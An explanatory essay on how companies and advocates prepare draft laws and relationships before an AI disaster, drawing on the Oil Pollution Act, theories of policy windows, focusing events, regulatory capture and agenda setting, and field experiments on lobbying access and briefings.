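# How companies and advocates try to shape, in advance, the laws that follow an AI disaster

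## What it means to engage lawmakers before a disaster

For fourteen years the US Congress tried to write a single law on who pays for oil spills, but a dispute over whether it should override the states' own programmes kept blocking it, according to *In the Wake of the Exxon Valdez*, an analysis of the law Congress eventually passed. In 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez hit a reef in Alaska and spilled 11 million gallons of crude. Both chambers passed the law, the Oil Pollution Act, in August 1990 with no votes against it.

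People who work on policy often conclude from such stories that if they reach lawmakers before a disaster, the law that follows will be closer to the one they wanted. Advance engagement means contacting lawmakers and officials before a disaster to influence the law made after it. It includes briefings, draft text, testimony, coalition building and campaign money. Companies, trade groups, advocates and government agencies all do it. Among people who worry about artificial intelligence, the idea has become a programme of its own. *An AI threat looms and we are not prepared*, an opinion piece published in The Progressive in April 2026, calls for "prepared legislation on the shelf" for whatever kind of AI catastrophe comes first.

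Engaging lawmakers before a disaster differs from crisis public relations, emergency response and ordinary lobbying. Crisis public relations addresses customers, journalists and investors to protect a reputation after something has gone wrong. Emergency response tries to stop the harm itself, for example by containing an oil spill, shutting down a system or restoring a hospital's computers. In a March 2026 report on AI crises, the London policy institute Chatham House treats draft agreements that diplomats can use after a crisis separately from rapid-response teams and "kill switches". Ordinary lobbying concerns a bill that is already moving, so lobbyists have a text to amend and votes to count. People who engage lawmakers in advance have neither, and may never get them, because the disaster may not happen or may not be the kind they prepared for.

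In practice, engaging lawmakers before a disaster is hard to distinguish from ordinary lobbying. The timeline in *30 Years Ago*, a history of the Oil Pollution Act by the US ocean agency NOAA, opens with a House bill of 16 March 1989, eight days before the Exxon Valdez wreck. The bill's supporters were presumably lobbying in the usual way, but they ended up with what policy people call a ready-made proposal, meaning a bill, report or draft rule that exists before a disaster and that lawmakers can adopt afterward. Quite a lot of useful preparation is probably accidental in this way, consisting of failed bills that somebody kept.

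### Before the event, just after it, and in the rulemaking

The time before a disaster is the longest and quietest of the three periods in which influence is possible. Much of the work is private briefing, and much of that goes to legislative staff, who do most of the drafting. *The Pre-Positioning Problem*, an essay on AI advocacy by gabsherm, argues that members of Congress take cues from people they already trust, who are often their own staffers. Staff also keep old drafts and decide which one to revive. Agencies write proposals too, usually for powers they want.

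Other methods are more public. Groups testify at hearings and circulate model bills. Companies give to campaigns, hire former officials for their contacts, and write voluntary standards. Twelve frontier developers (companies that train the most capable AI models) published their own safety frameworks in 2025, according to the Progressive piece, which criticises them for doing so "without public input or democratic mandate". A legislature can easily copy a standard that firms already follow, and those firms would have little to change if it became law. Trade groups do much the same for a whole industry, while advocacy groups, which usually have less money, rely on expertise and draft bills. One organisation may use several methods at once. In September 2026, for example, OpenAI asked Congress for mandatory safety rules, backed four California bills and promised to develop industry standards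 with other laboratories.

In the weeks or months after the event, the same people take phone calls, send short memos, testify and offer amendments. Advice for this period tends to assume there will be no time to think. *You, yes you, need a February 2020 checklist for AI policy* tells every AI policy organisation to list specific tasks for the one to three crises it considers most likely, and to update the list twice a year. Its author has heard that such planning helped some people respond to the July 2026 breach at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This is weak evidence, because it is second-hand and comes from readers who liked the memo.

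This middle period can also last far longer than the word "crisis" suggests. The Oil Pollution Act was signed nearly 17 months after the Exxon Valdez spill, even though both parties, the industry and environmental groups agreed that there should be a law. *How Long to Pass an Oil Spill Bill?* (Mulkern, 2010) rounds the delay up to 18 months. In *Introducing the Oil Pollution Act of 1990*, Moorman and Stone attribute the unanimous votes for the Act to public concern over the Exxon Valdez and over three more offshore spills that happened in the meantime, within 24 hours of one another.

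The next stage is rulemaking, in which an agency turns a statute into detailed binding rules, usually after public comment. The Oil Pollution Act gave the Coast Guard six months to divide the country into response areas and another twelve to write plans for them. Regulations for the industry's own plans had a two-year deadline. Environment Hawaii's *Congress Gets Tough On Spillers* projected from these steps that the first ship would sail under an approved plan in about August 1993, more than four years after the wreck. By that stage most of the public has stopped watching, but the companies that must comply are still filing written comments, supplying technical data and meeting agency officials.

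### How a US bill moves

Only a member of the House or Senate can introduce a bill, so an outside group with a draft needs a member to carry it. The bill goes to a committee, which receives far more bills than it can work on, and the chair decides which ones get attention. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025) describes the next steps. The committee may hold a hearing, but the markup matters more. At this meeting, members vote on amendments and then on whether to send the bill to the full chamber. The chair picks the text for the markup and can choose a new draft over any bill that members have introduced.

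The House passes most bills under "suspension of the rules", which allows 40 minutes of debate and no floor amendments, and requires a two-thirds majority. The Senate is slower because no rule lets a simple majority end debate on most bills. Opponents can filibuster by threatening to prolong the debate, and stopping them usually takes three-fifths of the senators and several days. A senator can try to avoid this delay by asking for unanimous consent to set a rule aside, but one objection defeats the request, according to the Senate glossary's entry on unanimous consent. Both chambers must agree to identical text, which the president then signs or vetoes. A bill that has not become law when the two-year Congress ends expires, and its supporters have to introduce it again.

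These fast routes favour bills whose text is already settled. Suspension of the rules bars amendments from the floor, and unanimous consent works only if every senator is willing to let the bill pass as it stands. A bill that moves quickly has therefore mostly stopped changing before the chamber takes it up, and ideas first raised that week come too late. The text may still have been written after the disaster, since a draft can be settled within a month.

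Two more terms describe ways a stuck proposal can get through. A "must pass" bill, in the same glossary, is one that Congress has to enact, such as the annual bills that fund the government. Members attach unrelated provisions, called "riders", to such bills. In November 2025 House Republican leaders considered using the annual defence bill to carry a provision against state AI laws, according to *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*, a report by the think tank Center for American Progress. A provision in a large bill can still be removed before the bill passes. *State Autonomy in AI Governance* (Hung, 2026) describes how the Senate struck a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a large budget bill on 1 July 2025. The other term is the lame-duck session, which the Congressional Research Service's *Lame Duck Sessions of Congress, 1935-2020*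 (2022) defines as any meeting of Congress between the November election and the following 3 January. It's the last chance for bills that would otherwise expire, and some of the members voting have already lost re-election.

The provisions in both of those AI examples concerned preemption, a federal law's displacement of state laws on the same subject, which had also held up the oil-spill bills. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption* explains that a federal statute can preempt state law explicitly, or courts can infer that intent from its structure and purpose. Companies care about how far the preemption goes. A guide from Duke University (2022) distinguishes floor preemption, in which the federal law sets a minimum and a "savings clause" lets states be stricter, from ceiling preemption, in which states may not go further. A separate kind of savings clause preserves the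 right to sue under state law, and a sunset clause makes a provision lapse after a set time. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a bipartisan House draft of June 2026 would preempt state AI laws for three years. Because these provisions can be combined in different ways, two groups can both campaign for "a federal AI law" and want nearly opposite things.

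### What lobbying reports reveal and omit

Lobbying is paid or organised contact with officials to affect a law or rule, and U.S. federal law requires some of it to be disclosed. The definition in the U.S. Code covers contacts about "legislative proposals" as well as bills, so a paid lobbyist who briefs a Senate staffer on a law that nobody has introduced is lobbying. In principle, disclosure reports should therefore include lobbying done before a disaster.

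Much of this engagement doesn't require anyone to register as a lobbyist. Under the Clerk of the House's *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2025), a person becomes a lobbyist for a client only by contacting officials more than once and spending at least 20 percent of their time for that client on lobbying over three months. Even with a lobbyist on staff, a lobbying firm need not register if it earns no more than $3,500 a quarter from the client for lobbying, and an organisation that lobbies for itself need not register if it spends no more than $16,000 a quarter. In one of the guidance's examples, a law firm has two lawyers working for a client. One talks to officials but spends only 15 percent of her time for the client on lobbying, while the other spends 25 percent but talks to no officials. The firm need not register, whatever it earns, because neither lawyer meets both conditions.

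Those who do register report every quarter. They list the issues and any bill numbers, the chambers and agencies contacted, their lobbyists' names, and income or spending to the nearest $10,000. They don't have to name the member or staffer they spoke to, or state which side they took. The statute also exempts testimony, publications, public comments on proposed rules, and written answers to an official's request for specific information. The last exemption matters here because a group that has made itself useful to a committee's staff will get such requests. The law doesn't cover grassroots campaigns or state lobbying either. Reported federal lobbying revenue passed $5 billion in 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Social Media ‘Unlobbyists’ Sway Powerful But Dodge Disclosure* (2026), and that figure largely excludes polling, public relations and strategic advice from former lawmakers.

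The lobbying reports that people do file are fairly accurate about money. GAO, Congress's audit office, checked a sample of 101 quarterly reports. Its *2025 Lobbying Disclosure* (2026) estimates that lobbyists can document the income or expenses in 94 percent of such reports, but that about 22 percent may fail to properly disclose lobbyists' past government jobs. That gap makes the reports less useful for studying the hiring of former officials. About half the reports list contact with a federal agency, which shows how much lobbying happens outside Congress. The audit doesn't cover people who should have registered but never did. A researcher can use the filings to see roughly who paid for contact, on what subject and in which quarter, but will struggle to tell a briefing about a possible future disaster from one about an upcoming vote.

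### Four claims, and what could support them

The case for advance engagement, and the usual worry about its results, rest on four claims:

1. Disasters make new law more likely.
2. The law that passes is mostly text that someone prepared earlier.
3. Those who engaged earlier get more of what they want.
4. Laws passed after a disaster are worse than laws passed before one.

A disaster might make a law more likely even if legislators write it from scratch. Old text might also dominate while most of those who engaged early lose, because lawmakers used somebody else's draft. Gabsherm makes a strong claim for the influence of old text, arguing that crisis legislation is "determined almost entirely by proposals that were already written", along with relationships and trust built in advance. But Gabsherm concedes that in all three of the essay's American examples (the 2001 Patriot Act, the 2008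 bank rescue and a 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks) the law came out of relationships inside government. Even if old text won each time, the examples give outside advocates little reason to think that their own briefings would have succeeded.

Each kind of evidence bears on only some of the claims. Theories of policy change, which use concepts such as policy windows and focusing events, explain why prepared text might be adopted but not how often it is. In field experiments, researchers randomly choose which legislators or officials receive a briefing or a call, so they can attribute later differences in behaviour to the contact. These experiments help show whether engagement works, at least in ordinary times, since nobody can assign disasters at random. Statistical studies of many disasters can test whether a disaster makes a law more likely, but they are poor at detecting whose wording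 ended up in it. Case histories, such as that of the 1938 US drug law, are better for this because a reader can compare the earlier draft with the statute. Evaluations made years later can help assess a law's quality if there is a similar law from calmer times to compare it with. The record on AI is the most relevant but also the shortest, and many of its outcomes are still undecided.

The evidence people cite is mostly lists of disasters and the laws they led to. A journal article, *The Oil Pollution Act of 1990*, gives a typical list: toxic waste at Love Canal led to the Superfund clean-up law, the chemical disaster at Bhopal led to a law on emergency planning, and the Exxon Valdez spill led to the Oil Pollution Act. *The Milton Friedman Model of Policy Change*, an advocate's essay that argues from the September 11 attacks and the 2008 financial crisis, reports that good counter-examples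 are hard to find.

Disasters that led to little or no new law aren't that hard to find. Mulkern was writing in August 2010 because Congress was struggling to respond to another huge oil spill, this one in the Gulf of Mexico. Chatham House judges that COVID-19 left "little or no durable international architecture" for similar threats. It also judges that the 2017 WannaCry attack, which infected more than 200,000 computers in a day, led to reforms in Britain but to very little internationally. In September 2026 CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* described House Democrats asking the Speaker to delay a recess until the chamber passed AI safeguards. People who compile lists of disasters and the laws that followed start from the laws, so they leave out cases like these.

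Suppose, as an invented example, that a list contains three disasters, each followed by a law. Thirty disasters of similar size, including those three, happened over the same years. Laws then followed only 10 percent of the disasters, not the 100 percent a reader might infer from the list. Now suppose that Congress also passes a comparable law in 10 percent of similar stretches of time without a disaster. Then, although every entry on the list is true, the disasters did not make a law more likely.

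The claim that early engagement helps has the same problem. Groups that start early tend to be rich, well connected or already close to the committee chair, so they might have done just as well by starting late. The oil-spill case supports the first claim better than most cases do, because Congress's fourteen years of failure to pass a bill are decent evidence of what it would have done without the wreck. But the unanimous vote doesn't show whether the people behind the stalled bills got the terms they wanted. Judging that would require knowing what they were asking for in 1988.

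## Theories of why laws after disasters follow earlier drafts

Political scientists usually explain the reuse of old drafts with a theory from John Kingdon's 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*. Kingdon spent several years interviewing people in and around the US government about health and transport policy. To explain how they worked, he turned to the "garbage can" model of organisations, in which people already have favourite solutions and wait for a decision to attach them to. The people he interviewed didn't follow the textbook sequence, in which officials notice a problem, look for solutions and choose the best one. In passages collected in the University of Utah's *Garbage Can As a Model of Policy Making*, Kingdon adds that people debate solutions partly out of self-interest, for instance to keep a job or expand their unit, whether or not any problem calls for them.

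### Kingdon's three streams

Kingdon described three parallel streams, and Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) describes them in much the same way four decades later. The problem stream consists of conditions that officials have come to think need action, sometimes because a major event drew attention to them. The policy stream consists of proposals, which experts and officials work on almost constantly. The politics stream consists of elections, changes of government and the public mood. A policy window is a short period when a problem, a ready proposal and political will coincide, so a law can pass.

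A disaster can create a problem overnight, and often the political will to address it, but it doesn't produce a proposal. Kingdon thought a good one takes years to develop. Specialists discuss an idea over lunch, in papers and at hearings, and legislators introduce bills that fail, then amend them and try again. Kingdon called this process "softening up" and compared the ideas to molecules in a primeval soup, where a few combine and last. *Three habits of successful policy entrepreneurs* (Cairney, 2018) quotes his conclusion that once a window of opportunity opens, "it is too late to develop a new proposal from scratch".

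As Cairney reads the theory, a proposal is ready only when it is workable and acceptable to enough of the people who deal with the subject, so they need to have seen it. gabsherm advises AI advocates to keep proposals short enough to anchor a negotiation and to circulate them widely before a crisis. But everyone whose agreement is needed will want something, so the version that is ready when the disaster comes may differ from what the first drafters intended. The law could then be mostly old text and still give the people who began the work little of what they wanted.

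One disaster can also fit several drafts. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis describe Kingdon's framework as an account of policymaking under ambiguity, when people can think about the same problem in more than one way. If criminals used an AI model to shut down a hospital network, legislators could blame the hospital's security, the AI company's safeguards or the police, and each diagnosis comes with its own set of proposals. A group that engages early therefore has to persuade lawmakers to accept its description of the problem before they will accept its draft.

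In Kingdon's theory, prepared groups have an advantage over unprepared ones, but they may still not get a law. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) write that many policy windows open and that most close before anyone can use them. Crossley (2022), in *The opening of a policy window*, quotes a policy analyst from Kingdon's book who compared advocates to surfers who must be ready to paddle when the big wave comes. Kingdon was studying the US federal government, and Cairney reports that later studies of regional governments and smaller countries found advocates who could do more to create opportunities themselves. The odds may therefore be better in smaller jurisdictions, which is a reason for American groups to look at state legislatures.

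The theory is hard to test because a researcher can explain a law's passage by saying that the streams met, and its failure by saying that the window closed too soon. Cairney, who is broadly sympathetic to the theory, complains that most scholars use the metaphor superficially and don't connect its concepts to their results. The argument from speed is easier to check, and it looks weaker in some cases, such as the Oil Pollution Act, which took nearly 17 months, long enough to write a bill from scratch. Earlier work may have helped there mainly because the parties already knew where they disagreed.

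### Disasters and the people ready to use them

Thomas Birkland, another political scientist, asked why some disasters change policy more than others. He calls the kind that can a focusing event: a sudden, rare and visibly harmful event that the public and policymakers learn of at about the same time. The harm usually falls on a particular place or group, or suggests that worse could follow. The timing matters because officials and companies that learn of a danger months before everyone else can settle on an explanation and perhaps a modest remedy. When a tanker hits a reef, they have no such head start, so groups that normally lose policy disputes get a chance to describe the problem first.

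In *After Disaster*, Birkland compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. A disaster's effect on policy depended a good deal on whether an organised policy community of officials, experts and groups worked on the subject between disasters. Seismologists and engineers wanted research money and better building standards, and could use each new earthquake to argue for them. Hurricanes did at least as much damage, but no comparable lobby pushed for prevention, and Congress talked mostly about relief.

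Even when advocates are organised, though, a disaster may not lead to concrete results. Birkland contrasts the Exxon Valdez, whose highly visible damage broke the deadlock over oil spills, with the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which had less concrete results. The accident's effects were intangible, and nuclear politics was already polarised. Both sides were organised, and each interpreted the accident to suit itself.

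If Birkland is right, advance engagement works mainly by building a community that will still exist when the disaster happens, and even a clever draft is of little use without people to promote it. This fits his comparison of four hazards well, but four is a small sample. Oil spills and nuclear accidents differ in many ways besides how their lobbies are organised, including how easily a television crew can film the harm.

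### Public anger against organised industry

Kingdon and Birkland say little about whom the resulting law serves. Scholars of regulation have two older accounts of this. In the "tragedy" account, a dramatic event shows the harm an unregulated market can do, the public is outraged, and elected officials respond with regulation. The main rival account is capture theory. *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (Carpenter and Sin 2007), a study of the 1938 US drug law, contrasts the two.

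Regulatory capture occurs when rules or their enforcement serve the regulated industry instead of the public. The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries generally seek regulation because the state can do things for them that they can't do themselves, such as keeping competitors out. One of his examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not approved a single new trunk airline since Congress created the board in 1938.

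Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) had already offered a reason why voters would put up with what Stigler described. People who share an interest don't automatically act on it, because each of them gets the benefit whether or not they help. The problem is worst in large groups whose members each have little at stake. Suppose a rule would cost ten companies $10 million each and save 100 million people $2 each. The public would gain $200 million, twice what the companies would lose. Yet few people would spend an afternoon campaigning for $2, while each company could sensibly pay several lobbyists for a year to save $10 million. The companies are also few enough to notice if one of them isn't contributing.

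A disaster temporarily eases Olson's collective action problem, because millions of people pay attention without anyone having to organise them, and a legislator who ignores them takes a risk. The legal scholar John Coffee defends law made after crises on roughly this ground, while Roberta Romano, also a legal scholar, distrusts it because she considers it hasty. But the outrage fades, and the companies are still involved when the agency writes its detailed rules. Both accounts could therefore be true of the same statute, if public anger leads legislators to pass it and organised interests determine much of its content.

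The two accounts differ on how much a company gains by engaging lawmakers before a disaster. On the tragedy account, a company's earlier briefings shouldn't help it much, because the public wants the opposite of what the company asked for. If Stigler is right, the new law should contain things the industry already wanted, above all rules that large firms can afford to follow and new ones can't. A researcher could test the two accounts by comparing the statute with the industry's requests from before the disaster. Looking only at the industry's position afterwards is misleading, because a company that endorses a bill may have written it or concluded that it can't stop it.

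### Lobbying as free staff work

Capture theory is vague about what lobbyists do from day to day. *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (Hall and Deardorff, 2006) starts from the fact that lobbyists spend most of their time with legislators who already agree with them. That would be odd if they aimed to buy votes or change minds, since undecided legislators would be better targets. Interest groups' contributions also seem too small to buy votes. One careful study cited in the paper found that farm groups increased their contributions by only about $180 during the debate on the 1985 farm bill.

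One theory is that lobbyists give their allies free help. A legislator cares about many subjects and has too few staff to work on them all, whereas a lobbyist specialises in one or two. The lobbyist can provide analysis, drafting, speeches and political intelligence, such as a count of likely votes. This help lets the legislator do more to achieve their existing goals but does not change those goals.

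Hall and Deardorff distinguish two forms of help that lobbyists give legislators. Suppose a congressional office has 100 hours of staff time and spends 10 of them on AI. A lobbyist writes a speech that the member was going to give anyway, which saves 10 hours. If the office keeps dividing its time the same way, it spends one of the saved hours on AI and nine on other work. Suppose instead that the lobbyist offers an idea for an amendment and agrees to match each hour a staffer spends working out the details. The office gets this help only if it puts in its own time, but each hour it spends on AI achieves more than before, so it has a reason to move staff from other work. Hall and Deardorff think most lobbying resembles this second form, which they call a matching grant.

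The theory predicts that lobbyists will concentrate on their strongest allies, especially the most effective ones, such as committee leaders. It also predicts that lobbying opponents or uncommitted members won't make them more active. Public interest groups with no campaign money should still get access if their information is good, because busy offices need it. This last prediction is the most encouraging for advocacy groups, and it is consistent with how regularly think tanks without political funds testify.

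Work finished in advance should be most useful just after a disaster, when staff are busiest and legislators who had no interest in the subject a month earlier need something to propose. Before the disaster the same help may achieve little, because an office that gives the issue low priority will use the saved time on issues it ranks higher. The theory also concerns how much effort legislators make, which doesn't guarantee success, since opposing groups subsidise their own allies and both sides may simply work harder. Hall and Miler (2008) extend the argument to oversight, where lobbyists help sympathetic legislators challenge an agency's decisions. That gives groups a reason to keep up the relationship after the law has passed.

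### Quiet and noisy politics

Free help to legislators gets a company further when the public is paying little attention. *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (Culpepper, 2011), a study of the rules on corporate control in Europe and Japan, argues that managers usually got the rules they wanted through lobbying capacity and legislators' deference to their expertise, more than through campaign donations. The closing chapter, *Business Power and Democratic Politics*, summarizes the argument: "business power goes down as political salience goes up," where salience means how much the public cares about an issue. The public cared much less about takeover rules than about executive pay.

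Mark Smith examined well over 2,000 issues on which the US Chamber of Commerce took a position and likewise found that it tended to lose unless public opinion was on its side, according to a summary in American Affairs. Voters often follow the issues on which all of American business campaigns together, so the Chamber's record probably understates how well single companies do on obscure ones.

Public attention can also split an industry. *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times* (Culpepper 2021) describes how British banks stopped acting as a bloc after the financial crisis. Once it was clear that the government would force structural changes on large banks, each bank focused on its own difficulties. Quiet deals still survived in Hungary, where the government imposed punishing taxes on foreign banks but kept its bargains with German car makers.

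This argument implies that a company should engage early, when it can settle matters with a few officials. A disaster then makes its preparation less useful, at least on the points the public follows. Advocates make little progress for years but get a much better hearing once the issue has wide public attention. Even after a disaster, though, most people follow a simple question, such as whether Congress will make AI companies test their models. Very few follow the definition of a covered model or the wording of an exemption. Those details probably get little public attention at any stage, and they can determine how much the law requires.

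Companies and advocates can also affect how much public attention an issue gets. Morgan and Ibsen (2021), in *Quiet Politics and the Power of Business*, stress that people create salience and that it isn't a fixed property of a subject. In Culpepper's example from Switzerland, business associations argued that a proposed inheritance tax would kill small firms, the press took up this argument, and voters rejected the tax.

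### What control of the text is worth, in numbers

These theories help explain who supplies the text of a law, but they don't show how much supplying it is worth. *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) presents a model that allows a rough calculation. In the model, an official proposes a school budget and local voters accept or reject it. If they reject it, spending falls back to a level set by law. The official is the agenda setter, the person who decides what goes to a vote. Because voters can't propose their own budget, they will accept more spending than they want if the fallback is bad enough.

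The same reasoning applies to a safety law whose strictness can range from 0 to 100 and is currently 10. The median legislator, who has half the chamber on either side, wants 20. Each legislator votes for whichever option is closer to their own ideal, and for the bill in a tie. Leadership puts one bill to a vote and allows no amendments. The current law is 10 points from what the median legislator wants, so any bill from 10 to 30 passes. A company that wants 30 drafts a bill at 30 and gets it. An advocate who wants 90 drafts the same bill, because nothing stricter would pass.

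Then a disaster happens and the median wants 50. The law in force, at 10, is now 40 points away, so anything from 10 to 90 passes. In general, if the law in force is at *q* and the median wants a stricter law at *m*, any law from *q* to 2*m* − *q* passes. The company's draft still produces 30, but the advocate's produces 90. The choice of drafter, which made no difference before the disaster, now makes a difference of 60 points, although each side wants the same law as before.

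If legislators can amend the bill freely, writing the first draft loses most of its advantage. One legislator can replace a bill at 90 with one at 70, which a majority prefers, and another can replace that with one at 60. Amendments stop at 50, the median legislator's ideal, because no majority prefers anything else to it. The result is the same if the company wrote the first draft.

| Situation | Company drafts | Advocate drafts | Difference |
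|---|---|---|---|
| Before the disaster, no amendments | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| After the disaster, no amendments | 30 | 90 | 60 |
| The same, but the bill needs two-thirds | 30 | 60 | 30 |
| The same, by simple majority, but the law was already at 30 | 30 | 70 | 40 |
| After the disaster, free amendment | 50 | 50 | 0 |

The people who write a draft therefore have more influence over the final law when legislators act in haste and under rules that limit amendments. The two conditions often occur together, but haste can be enough by itself, since members who received the text that morning can do little with a right to amend it. A law that passes slowly, like the Oil Pollution Act, should end up closer to what the median legislator wants than one that passes in a week.

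The two-thirds case matters because suspension of the rules, the House's fast route, needs that majority. Suppose a third of the members want less than 35. The bill must then satisfy a member at 35, who is 25 points above the law in force and so will accept nothing higher than 60. The fast route protects the drafter from amendments but makes an extreme draft harder to pass. In this example the advocate gives up 30 points, while the company gives up nothing.

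The row with a law already at 30 follows from Romer and Rosenthal's main result, that the setter gains more when the fallback is worse. They concluded, surprisingly, that voters can be better off when officials may raise some tax without asking them, because this removes the threat of having no funding at all. A modest safety law passed before a disaster would have a similar effect. With the law at 30, the range after the disaster is 30 to 70, so the advocate can no longer get 90. A company that expects its opponents to draft the law after a disaster therefore has a reason to accept a weak law now.

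Rosenthal (2012), in *The Setter Model*, concedes that the model puts "enormous, restrictive structure" on politics. Romer and Rosenthal assume a single vote, with no trading of support between bills, and a setter who knows how everyone will vote. If there can be later votes, a legislator who expects a better bill next month can reject 90 without being stuck at 10. The version here also has one chamber and no president, and it puts the whole law on one scale, when a real bill might be strict on testing and lenient on liability. It assumes the median legislator's move from 20 to 50, so it can't show that disasters make lawmakers want stricter law.

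Relaxing the assumptions can also strengthen the setter. In *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature*, Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2023) let the setter make one proposal after another, each adjusted to whatever passed before. They prove that the setter then gets her favourite outcome whatever the law was at the start, even if voters anticipate later proposals. The proof requires that there is nearly always another change that suits both the setter and some majority. This holds when policies have many dimensions or divide up benefits, but not on a single scale of strictness, where no policy can win a majority against 50. Real bills have many provisions, so the calculation above may understate the setter's power.

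For outside groups, the most doubtful assumption is that whoever writes the draft also controls the vote. The committee chair doesn't have to use a bill written by a company or an advocate. If the chair has a preferred version and time to edit, two very different drafts will reach the floor as the same bill. An outsider's wording survives when the chair agrees with it, doesn't care, or lacks the staff to rewrite it before the vote.

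## Field experiments on briefings, access and lobbying

In a field experiment, researchers randomly choose which officials a group contacts, so the results can separate the effect of lobbying from the effects of the money and allies that early lobbyists tend to have. Political scientists have run such experiments on members of Congress, state legislators and mayors, and have found effects ranging from large to none.

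### Getting a meeting

In the summer of 2013 the liberal group CREDO Action requested meetings with 191 House offices, all of one party, to ask members to cosponsor, or publicly support, a bill banning a chemical. Kalla and Broockman (2016), in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, used these requests to test whether campaign donations help people get meetings. About a dozen CREDO members in each district had agreed to attend, and all of them had given to political campaigns. The emails to 64 randomly chosen offices called them "local campaign donors", while the emails to the other 127 called them "local constituents".

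Offices agreed to some kind of meeting about equally often whether the groups were described as donors (48 percent) or constituents (43 percent), but the donors met more senior people. Eight of the 64 donor groups, or 12.5 percent, met with the member of Congress or the chief of staff, compared with three of the 127 constituent groups, or 2.4 percent. If the word "donor" made no difference, chance would produce a gap that large less than 1 percent of the time. The evidence is weaker for meetings with the member in person. The rates were 7.8 percent for donors and 2.4 percent for constituents, a gap that chance would produce about 7 percent of the time.

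The headline ratio is therefore based on eleven meetings. Kalla and Broockman also acknowledge that staff may have expected donors to know or care more about the bill, so the hope of a donation may not be the reason donors got better meetings. There is also no sign that the better meetings helped the bill. Only nine members cosponsored it during the study, the same proportion from each group of offices, and the House never voted on it. With so few cosponsors, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect.

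Donors may have no such advantage when officials have less choice about how to respond. Jenkins, Landgrave and Martinez, in *Do political donors have greater access to government officials*, used freedom-of-information requests to municipalities in five states and did not find that donors had greater access. The law requires cities to answer these requests, but it doesn't require a chief of staff to grant a meeting.

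### Briefings on bills already written

Access is useful to a group only if it changes what the official does. In *Legislating while Learning*, Zelizer (2018) tested this in a state legislature using 16 bills meant to help veterans. A Veterans Caucus staffer briefed 76 legislators one on one, each on four randomly chosen bills. Legislators cosponsored 13.5 percent of the bills in their briefings and 8.1 percent of the others. The 95 percent confidence interval for the 5.4-point difference runs from 1.1 to 9.6 points, so the true effect could be slight or more than double the cosponsorship rate.

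The briefings mainly affected legislators who already tended to cosponsor other bills by the same sponsor, which fits the theory that lobbyists mostly help their allies do more. A briefing could also reduce support. One briefing covered a serious drafting error in a bill, and legislators briefed on that bill were about 17 percentage points less likely to vote for it. Zelizer warns that he singled out this bill after the fact, which makes the result less reliable.

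Conditions were about as favourable as they could be. None of the 579 lobbyists registered in the state represented veterans, so legislators had few other sources of information. Only one of the six bills that reached the floor drew any "no" votes. The staffer worked for the legislature and had no client.

A year later the same staffer briefed legislators in the same chamber again, while a disabled veteran who campaigned on veterans' issues gave other legislators the same information. *The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, 2023) reports this experiment and three more from a Northern state, which counted how many legislators endorsed higher-education funding on Twitter. In two of those three, a college's lobbyist asked every legislator to tweet support for two programmes but sent each of them a research report on only one, chosen at random. These two experiments therefore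 test the effect of the report, not of the contact itself. Later, in the third, the president of a trade association emailed information about higher-education funding to about half the legislators, chosen at random, and did not contact the rest. The adjusted differences in the table allow for some bills being more popular than others. The standard error indicates how far chance alone might move an estimate, and an estimate smaller than about twice its standard error is compatible with no effect.

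| What chance assigned | Support without it | Support with it | Adjusted difference, in points (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advocate's briefing, 2016 | 16.3% | 13.5% | −1.2 (2.1) |
| Staffer's briefing, 2016 | 16.3% | 26.7% | +4.0 (3.1) |
| College lobbyist's report by email, 2016 | 2.9% | 1.4% | −1.4 (1.4) |
| College lobbyist's report by email and post, 2017 | 3.4% | 2.4% | −0.9 (1.7) |
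| Association president's email, 2018 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0 (0.0) |

None of the three lobbyists' briefings, reports or emails had a detectable effect. Camp and colleagues conclude that information can influence legislators but that they are wary of it when it comes from a lobbyist. The evidence for that contrast is weaker than their abstract suggests. The staffer's briefings happened to cover two popular bills unusually often, and adjusting for this cuts the staffer's 10-point lead to 4 points, which could be due to chance. The gap between the staffer and the advocate is probably small enough to be due to chance as well.

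The evidence that the lobbyists' information had little effect is stronger, at least for the outcomes the researchers measured. But every bill had already been written, and Camp and colleagues suggest that lobbying may matter more during drafting or in committee. People who engage lawmakers before a disaster are mostly trying to influence those earlier stages.

### Messages from voters and dinners with lobbyists

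Ordinary voters seem to do better than the lobbyists did. In a 2009 experiment by Daniel Bergan in New Hampshire, volunteers emailed randomly chosen state legislators before a vote, sending each an average of about three messages. *Writing Your Representatives*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum that promotes such campaigns, reports that the emails raised support for the bill by 20 percentage points. It reports a 12-point increase from a similar campaign in Michigan and describes both results as statistically significant. *Constituent contacts can influence how legislators vote* (Bergan 2015) reports that Michigan legislators who got at least one call from a constituent were more likely to support the bill, whatever their party and however competitive their district.

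Twenty points is a large effect for three emails, and other evidence gives some reason to doubt it. *Understanding and Reducing Bias among Political and Social Elites* (Kalla 2018) reports a separate field experiment in which most state legislators weren't interested in learning what the public thought. Perhaps legislators take a message about a particular vote as a sign that somebody is watching, but don't take general information about public opinion that way. A 2020 experiment by Yan is consistent with this. According to Camp and colleagues' summary, phone calls from an interest group's employee made no difference to state legislators, while there was some evidence that calls from constituents did.

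If voters are the better messengers, groups that prepare for disasters will struggle to recruit them, because few people will write to a legislator about a law for something that hasn't happened. Recruiting voters becomes much easier after a disaster, but the groups' opponents can then do it too.

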